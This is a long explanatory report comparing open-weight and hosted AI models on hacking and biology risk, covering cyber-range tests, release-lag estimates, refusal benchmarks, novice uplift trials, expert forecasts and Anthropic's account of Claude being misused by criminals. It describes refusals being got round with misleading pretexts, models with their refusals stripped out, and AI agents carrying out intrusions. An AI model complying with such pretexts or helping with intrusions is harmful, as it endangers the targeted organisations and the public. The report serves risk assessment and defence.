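In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its first comparison of open-weight and hosted models at hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. It sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen required a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten.

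GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. In 2025, the institute's internal tests had put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind.

Short tasks test one skill at a time, but an intruder has to combine many, so the institute also uses cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

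The institute combines these results to estimate that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months. It has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the ranges as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to take the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. If long plans are the problem, a new version that is better at long office tasks would also be better at intrusions.

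Open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but repetition helps only if the model sometimes succeeds, and V4-Pro stopped well short of the end of the range. Refusals hardly affected the tests. The institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

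### Kimi K3 in a simulated company network

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out too late for that study. The institute tested it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its US government counterpart. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before Moonshot AI released the weights, and updated it in August.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model tries to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. A weak exploit only crashes the browser, while the most serious kind lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The exact scores in the table's first row come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

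| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited in the most serious way, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts. Four hosted models had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate between 0.3% and 45%, at 95% confidence. The average step reached is also only a rough measure of progress, because some steps are much harder than others, so reaching step 17 doesn't necessarily mean doing half the work.

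UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, vulnerable and weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it network access. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The testers had switched off the filters on the American models to measure the models' full ability. A criminal with an ordinary account would face those filters and might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger hosted model, but the assessment didn't measure this difference.

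K3 does almost as well as the best hosted models on many general tests but is weak at writing exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such answers would contain little about exploits. If this is right, filters on hosted models also slow the progress of open-weight models trained on their answers. But the accusation is unproven, and Moonshot AI may have put less effort into K3's hacking ability. Another possibility is that Moonshot AI tuned K3 to do well on popular tests and made it somewhat worse at other tasks, as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects in *Import AI 465*.

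### Why the range is easier than a defended network

The Last Ones has no security staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, so a model can set off alarms without penalty. The model also starts with access to the network, whereas a criminal trying to extort a hospital first has to break in. Above all, the designers deliberately included a route through the network, so there is one to find if the model keeps looking. A real network may have an easier route or none.

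The institute has since built harder cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two hosted OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network with much stronger protection and no planted attack route. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

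Zero Energy is still easier than many real targets. It had automatic protection on its computers but nobody to respond to alarms, and the institute had to turn off one important Windows defence for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The published results don't include an open-weight model, so it is unknown how far K3 would get.

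### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In August 2026 Z.AI said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of further safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, later ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Two months earlier, K3 had been the first open-weight model to complete one, according to Realtid's Swedish article *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. In similar but not identical tests, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini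 4 Argon completed all twelve.

Anthropic's own tests suggest a much smaller gap. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic favours mandatory testing of capable models, including open-weight ones, so it has some interest in showing that they are dangerous. In its tests, the model had to write an exploit for a given flaw, whereas Irregular's scenarios require the model to choose its own route and recover when something fails.

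Some of GLM-5.3's scores may reflect memory more than skill. In one test, Irregular asked it to find flaws deliberately added to publicly available software. Realtid reports that the model could reproduce parts of the original code from memory, which contributed to about 80% of its successful runs. It would not have this advantage with a hospital's private software. But familiar code is also common in real systems, and Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could exploit some flaws after a fix was published but before it reached users.

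For its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI instead removed hacking-related material from the training text and practice tasks but kept general programming, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

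The filtered version failed twice as often as the unfiltered one, but it still solved four in five tasks and outperformed the previous Kimi model. This fits the view that programming ability is hard to filter out. Nobody outside Moonshot AI has verified the result, and the company did not say how much of the lost ability would return with retraining.

### How to calculate release lag

Release lag is the difference between two dates:

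lag = date of the open-weight release − earliest date on which a hosted model scored at least as high

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) measured the lag of open-weight models on a general index of ability. Moonshot AI published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. The lag was 95 days for the original K3 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

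The estimated lag depends on the day it is measured. No better open-weight model appeared during the next 29 days, so by December 3 K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Suppose a new open-weight model comes out every 90 days and always matches a hosted model that is 60 days old. The lag would be 60 days on each release day, grow to 150 just before the next release, and average 105. An estimate made on the day of an impressive release will therefore look more alarming than one made just before the next release.

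The starting date also matters. Moonshot AI offered K3 through its own service 11 days before anyone could download it. For misuse, the download date is the better choice, because the company could filter requests until then. Raschka counts only hosted models that the public could use, though laboratories may have had equally capable models in private for some time.

Estimates also differ in what they measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from many tests into a single index and estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier calculation gave three months. Its estimate for hacking alone is larger. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, scored as well as the best hosted models had 6 to 7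 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this figure in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model trailed closed models by less in hacking than in general ability. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, then four months old, and its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old. Lyptus Research, a firm that measures the length of the hacking tasks models can complete, found a lag of 5.7 months in hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

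| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Several | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
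| Epoch AI | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

All the estimates for 2026 fall between two and seven months. They are based on few models and very different tests, so their order within that range means little.

### What the lag gives defenders

The UK AI Security Institute regards the lag as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best hosted models have a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something as capable. Suppose that in January a hosted model becomes able to find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, and that an open-weight model can do the same on May 1. If the software's maker gets access to the hosted model on March 1 and needs six weeks to produce a fix, the hospital has less than three weeks to test and install it. Many hospitals would need longer, especially for equipment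 they can't easily switch off.

How much weaker open-weight models are depends on both their lag in months and how fast the best models improve. Lyptus Research estimates that the length of hacking task that models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, open-weight models that lag by m months can handle tasks 2^(−m/5.7) times as long as the best hosted models can. That is 61% as long with a four-month lag and 43% with a seven-month lag. If the best hosted model can do a job that takes an expert three hours, an open-weight model four to seven months behind can do one that takes an expert between about 1.3 and 1.8 hours.

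Progress is less smooth than this formula. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. The institute warned that its figure of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict when open-weight models will make the same jumps. K3 completed The Last Ones once, about three months after the institute reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so, but K3 remained far behind on ExploitBench.

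Attackers don't always need the best model. A hospital running old, unpatched software may be vulnerable to a model that is a year behind, and a shorter or longer lag would make no difference to its safety.

### Biology and chemistry

Nobody can build a safe biological equivalent of a cyber range, so testers ask models questions. GLM-5.2 did well on general science. It scored 91.4% in CAISI's testing on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, 92.9% for Mythos Preview and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On harder olympiad problems, it scored 74.5%, compared with 79% to 83% for the three hosted models. The gap with Mythos Preview was much wider at exploiting software flaws, where GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

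The scores on the graduate-level questions suggest that open-weight models have nearly caught up with hosted ones in textbook knowledge, although the questions are too easy to separate the best models, and a high score in general science doesn't show that a model could help with a weapon. RAND's researchers likewise found several open-weight models close to the frontier in their biosecurity tests. If so, a hosted model's advantage for a biologist is more in handling difficult problems than in knowledge, and its main protection against misuse is that it refuses to answer.

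CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI tested the American models with their normal filters on and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the test reflected the safeguards a misuser would encounter with each model. CAISI graded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. A detailed answer full of mistakes would therefore have counted as a failure of the safeguards, even though it might have misled an attacker.

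### What models agree to do

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, ran a broader test of models' willingness to help with terrorist misuse. For a pilot published in July 2026, it graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 possible terrorist uses of AI that the organisation's researchers had listed. Each model got one question at a time, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal.

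Each request came in three versions that differed only in the stated purpose. One stated a harmful purpose, one gave no purpose, and one claimed to come from a researcher. The models complied with 17% of the openly harmful versions and 42% of the research versions. A model can't verify who is asking. But real researchers need answers to some of these questions, so a model that ignored the stated purpose would have to either refuse them or help people who say they are terrorists.

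Models refused 57% of all requests outright. In another 15% of cases they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway, so a test that only looked for warnings would have overstated their safety. They refused about four in five requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about avoiding detection or planning with AI agents. Developers seem to have trained their models mainly to refuse the most obviously dangerous requests. Journalists and stalking victims need much of the same advice on avoiding detection, so refusing all such requests is harder to justify.

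CAISI also found that refusals depended on how people phrased a request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks with no openly malicious purpose. Realtid reports that Anthropic got a similar result with GLM-5.3, which refused plainly harmful requests but agreed to 64% of them when they came with a misleading explanation.

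In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed. The test scores each model out of 100 for how consistently it refuses, with more weight on the most serious subjects. A model fails if it scores below 90 or gives even one complete, specific answer about causing mass casualties.

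The rule about a single answer is strict. A model that wrongly answers one in every 200 questions about mass casualties has a 39% chance of failing if it gets 100 such questions. That is a reasonable standard for a service with millions of users, where rare mistakes happen every day, but the failure rate alone doesn't show how easily one person could get help, and the score is more informative about that.

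The released versions of open-weight and closed models scored about the same. Copies modified to remove refusals failed every time, and the score of one of Meta's Llama models fell from 97 points to about 3.

The released versions score similarly, which means that developers of open-weight models train them to refuse about as well as their competitors do, and that hosting a model doesn't guarantee good refusals.

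Refusals also block useful work, which the benchmark doesn't count. For that reason, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News, a model without refusals isn't necessarily harmful. He welcomed the benchmark as one signal among many but called some of the report's recommendations incompatible with open research. Tech Against Terrorism wants governments and developers to pay for independent benchmarks, a policy that might benefit it. It says the test cost only $500, so other groups could afford to run similar ones and compare results.

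The organisation acknowledges that its benchmark measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, not whether a person could act on it. Trials with people are a better test of that. The organisation also keeps a separate count of incidents in which attackers have used AI.

### Hardware as a barrier

The open-weight models that do best in these tests are too large for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in a file of about 1.56 terabytes. A high-end home graphics card has perhaps 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill about 49 cards. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a recommendation to run K3 on at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful processors, and a set-up in Mozilla's report on open models that uses 64 or more. Mozilla describes K3 as open but says most people who have the files could not run it.

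Most estimates of release lag compare the best open-weight model of any size with the best hosted one, so they don't account for the hardware needed to run the model. In Mozilla's figures, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below. Someone who runs a model privately on a single machine is therefore further behind than the usual estimate of about four months. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its own index, which uses a different scale from Mozilla's.

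Renting removes much of the barrier. The UK AI Security Institute put the cost of a long run of GLM-5.2 at $46, for example. However, the company providing the service then has some record of the customer. A skilled group could also modify a large model once and sell access to people who couldn't run it themselves, though police could try to find the service and shut it down.

Smaller models are also improving quickly. DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights and was released in January 2025, solved 16.7% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, when CAISI tested it. OpenAI's gpt-oss came out seven months later and solved 49.5%, although even its larger version has only 117 billion weights. Kimi K2 Thinking, a far larger model from November 2025, solved 40.0% but did better than gpt-oss on another hacking test, by 50.5% to 42.2%.

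A model's size therefore delays private use of a given level of ability more than it prevents such use. In a year or two, a single machine may be able to run a model as capable as one that needs a room of servers today, and a person planning an attack can wait for it. The length of this delay is less certain than that of release lag, because few institutes test small models for dangerous abilities. Institutes reasonably concentrate on the most capable releases, but a lone attacker who wants complete privacy is more likely to use a small model.

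## Trials with people and forecasts by experts

Open-weight models now score above human experts on several written tests of laboratory biology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection AI, compares 13 open-weight models, including Beam, on 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, while the median biologist, answering questions from their own field, scored below 31%.

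These scores don't show how much a person would achieve with the model's help. The test gives the model a precise question and a list of possible answers, whereas a person in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and then act on the reply. Reflection AI accepts that high scores on one of its tests do not establish that a model would "improve a user's experimental performance".

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), but nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to succeed in the laboratory.

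### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other means available. To measure it, researchers recruit volunteers, assign them at random to a group with a model or a group without one, and set both groups the same task. If the groups are large enough, random assignment spreads talent and diligence about evenly between them, so a clear difference in results probably comes from the model. A common measure is the risk ratio:

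risk ratio = share who succeed with a model ÷ share who succeed without one

A ratio of 2 means that people with the model succeed twice as often as people without it, and a ratio of 1 means that the model makes no difference. The group without a model should still have internet access, because an attacker would.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Most of the researchers worked for Active Site, an American non-profit. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people the use of a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. None of the participants had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main methods, but half were from biological fields, so many already knew something of the subject.

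The researchers assigned 77 participants to use the internet and any current model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models were all hosted but ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial comes fairly close to testing what a novice would get from a downloaded model of the same ability.

The five tasks together imitated producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome, completion of the three core tasks, in advance, so they couldn't switch to a more striking measure later. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

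| People who complete all three core tasks | With models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when the researchers planned the trial | 31 (40.4%) | 14 (18.8%) |
| Median forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 21 (27%) | 9 (12%) |
| Actual result | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The risk ratio is 4/77 divided by 5/76, or 0.79, so the group with models did slightly worse. Two more successes would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the 6.6% of the group with the internet alone. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. If 6.6% is the true success rate with the internet alone, that interval corresponds to between about 1 and 13 successes among the 77 people with models.

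The researchers chose the trial's size expecting many more successes. They calculate that, with so few, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant nine or ten successes with models instead of about five. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference, though it is evidence against a very large effect.

Other results favoured the group with models. In one of the core tasks, growing human cells, 53 of the 77 people with models succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without. Those who succeeded with models also did so about six days earlier on average. The researchers tracked 22 stages across the tasks, and for 21 of them, more people reached the stage with models than without.

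Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the evidence from all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If their statistical assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence.) If 20% of novices can do a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that 28% can do it with a model, with a range of 15% to 52%. Researchers who choose an analysis after the trial have more freedom to find an effect, so this estimate deserves less weight than a planned one. Several other versions of the calculation gave similar overall figures.

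In the chat records, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they frequently supplied wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, which may explain why the benefit was modest. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

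Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, and heavier users were not clearly more successful. It is therefore unclear how much of the problem lay in the models and how much in the way novices used them. If it was mostly the latter, uplift could grow with practice even if the models stayed the same.

Lack of experience stopped most of the 153 novices, but nine completed the core tasks with a laboratory and materials and no teacher. Five of the nine had no AI.

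### Plans and computer tasks

In most earlier trials, people wrote plans, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan an attack with or without a model. The models made little difference to the plans, but participants used public versions that sometimes refused requests, so the study partly measured the effect of those refusals.

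OpenAI's trial, also published in January 2024, involved 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Participants who had a model used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the model raised the biologists' scores by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they tested are far behind current ones.

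Later trials by Anthropic found larger effects. In the company's 2025 test of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. In its 33-person test of Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists earned 64% of the available marks with a model and 37% without. None of the plans was fully viable. A plan can earn 90% of the marks and still fail because one step is wrong, so these ratios don't measure how much more likely an attack is to succeed. Anthropic was also testing its own products, though a developer has little commercial reason to exaggerate their danger to regulators.

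Novices gain the most from AI models on work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, so some must have ignored or spoiled good answers.

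The 4.16 figure measures accuracy and Hong's 1.4 measures completed tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, a gap is unsurprising, because in a computer-based task the user can just submit the model's answer. Novices therefore probably gain most in the stages of a biological project that involve only design and analysis, and less when they have to handle living material.

### How attackers differ from volunteers

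Hong's volunteers worked 20 hours a week, could not study at home and stopped after eight weeks, whereas someone who wanted to cause mass harm could keep trying for a year. But the volunteers also had advantages that an attacker would lack. They had a laboratory, materials and safety training, and did not need to hide their work. Some of their tasks were simplified, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project.

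The volunteers also worked alone, whereas members of a group can divide the work. As an invented example, suppose a project has three tasks and each person has a 30% chance of managing any one of them. Someone working alone would complete all three 2.7% of the time. In a group of five, only one person needs to manage each task, so the chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, per task and 58% for all three. This calculation overstates the group's advantage because it assumes that people's successes are independent, when members of a group often have the same gaps in their knowledge. Even so, a low completion rate among individuals doesn't rule out success by a group.

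The trial also leaves out people with more training. They may gain more from a model because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes, they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They also start closer to success, so even a small gain could matter more. The evidence that trained people benefit more is thin and comes from written plans. Hong's trial and a ten-person laboratory trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) both used novices. In Hong's trial, earlier experience of biology made no clear difference to how much the models helped with growing cells, but almost none of the participants had much experience.

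Hong's trial used models without further training in biology or connections to specialist laboratory software, both of which a skilled misuser could add to an open-weight model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. OpenAI did train gpt-oss further in biology, but it tested the resulting model on questions, not in a trial with people.

People can also now download better models than those in the trial. CAISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 to be about as capable in general as GPT-5.2, which is newer than any model in the trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also cites work showing that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Accurate guidance would have removed one of the problems Hong's participants had, but they would still have needed the skill to follow it. Measuring how much the better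 models help would require a new trial.

### Forecasts of biological risk

A trial can estimate whether people succeed at a task, but not how many people will attempt an attack or how many would die. Researchers have used forecasts to estimate those numbers. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people who have done well in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, ran the survey.

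The last column below multiplies each probability by 100,000 deaths. It gives a minimum, since an epidemic that counted could kill many more.

| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 | Expected deaths, at least |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% | 300 |
| A model matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
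| AI enables half of non-experts to do so, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% | 400 |

The safeguards that remove about nine tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario include a requirement that frontier models be proprietary, with closed weights. The 0.4% forecast therefore doesn't apply to a world in which people can download such models. The requirement appears in the fuller description of the study, but the key findings in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary list only two measures: protection against tricks that get past a model's refusals, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The combined figure doesn't show how much of the reduction the experts attributed to closed weights, since DNA screening would also hinder someone with a downloaded model.

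The estimates don't fit together well. A model that enables half of all non-experts to make a virus would be far more serious than one that does well on a test, yet the median estimate for it is lower. The difference is small and may be noise, but it suggests reading the figures as "several times the baseline" rather than as exact probabilities.

Most participants expected no model to match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute, working with SecureBio, found that o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts may have imagined that a model with such a score would also be more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be, so this result doesn't necessarily raise the current risk to 1.5%.

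A later survey supports that reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of Hong's trial and to estimate the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They defined a large outbreak as one that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage, and they included outbreaks from laboratory accidents. By then a model had met the condition under which the earlier group had put the risk at 1.5%, but the new group's median estimate was 0.3%.

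After learning the trial's result, 65 of them estimated the risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The result had surprised most of them, but the change was small, presumably because an outbreak depends on much more than whether a novice can learn laboratory work.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how the results of a new trial would change their estimates. If 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. The forecasters thought this result unlikely. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

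### Forecasts of other AI harms

The institute's regular panel of AI experts considered a wider set of harms in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

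Only part of that concerns the misuse of downloadable models by non-state actors. The panel thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. It ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents. The published estimates don't separate open-weight from hosted models, or criminals and terrorists from states.

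The panel's forecasts for cybercrime are more relevant to non-state actors, since criminal groups commit much of it. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Many respondents expected deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, to cause much of the increase. Open-weight models can already produce convincing messages, so a criminal doesn't need the most capable model to write them.

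### The Belfer Center's predictions

Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, on October 15, 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. The paper describes two invented attacks and makes nine predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI helps bring about. Its purpose is to identify the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could make such an attack possible.

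Stephen Casper explained the main expectations in a 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* An event counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The institute's panel used a financial threshold 100 times as high, so the two sets of forecasts can't be compared directly.

Casper expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model, which an attacker could modify for a few thousand dollars at most, or a hosted one with poor safeguards.

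This expectation would be clearly wrong if the attacker had used only a well-protected hosted model. But people might disagree about whether the model was well protected, because the attack itself would look like proof that it wasn't. An independent rating of each service's safeguards before any attack would make the expectation easier to test.

Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He is less certain about biology and chemistry, where researchers publish less and no major incident has occurred. For hacking, he reasons that open-weight models trail closed models by about six months, so one might match Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Published estimates of the lag are consistent with this, but they predict sudden jumps in ability poorly.

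### How far to trust the forecasts

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. Models matched top virologists on a test at least five years earlier than forecasters expected, but forecasters also expected about five times as many novices to succeed with models as did. Knowledge of the field didn't help much. The median virologist predicted that 40% of the novices with models would finish Hong's core tasks, and the median superforecaster predicted 16%, but only 5.2% did. Only 17 virologists took part, though, so the difference between the groups may be partly due to chance.

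Forecasts of rare disasters are much harder to check than forecasts of a trial's results. If the true risk of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3% a year, there is an 86% chance that none happens in 50 years. If the risk is five times as high, the chance is still 47%. Fifty years without such an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, and the technology would have changed long before then.

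A median can also hide wide disagreement. In the first round of Parry's survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after people saw the trial's result and one another's answers. Some of that narrowing was probably learning, but people also move towards a group's opinion when they have little other information.

Comparisons within a survey are more useful than its absolute figures. For example, Parry's respondents said that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double their estimate of the risk. Someone who disagrees can ask what the respondents think would still hold an attacker back. Short-range predictions are also more useful than distant ones, because they can be proved wrong. Testers can check Casper's expectation about hacking by giving each new open-weight model the tasks that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol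 have already done.

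## Misuse observed on hosted services and with downloaded models

Companies that host AI models can see some of what people actually do with them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company found and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models for hacking, fraud, propaganda, surveillance, weapons engineering and biological research. Anthropic's more capable Fable and Mythos models were involved only in one case of distillation. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates the report to September 10.

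Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical. The cases are evidence of what some misusers can do, but not of how common misuse is.

### Criminals and a lone activist

ShinyHunters is a loose criminal collective that steals data from companies and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Anthropic found several suspected affiliates using Claude. One broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers started with a single stolen login token and had full control of a company's cloud systems about three hours later.

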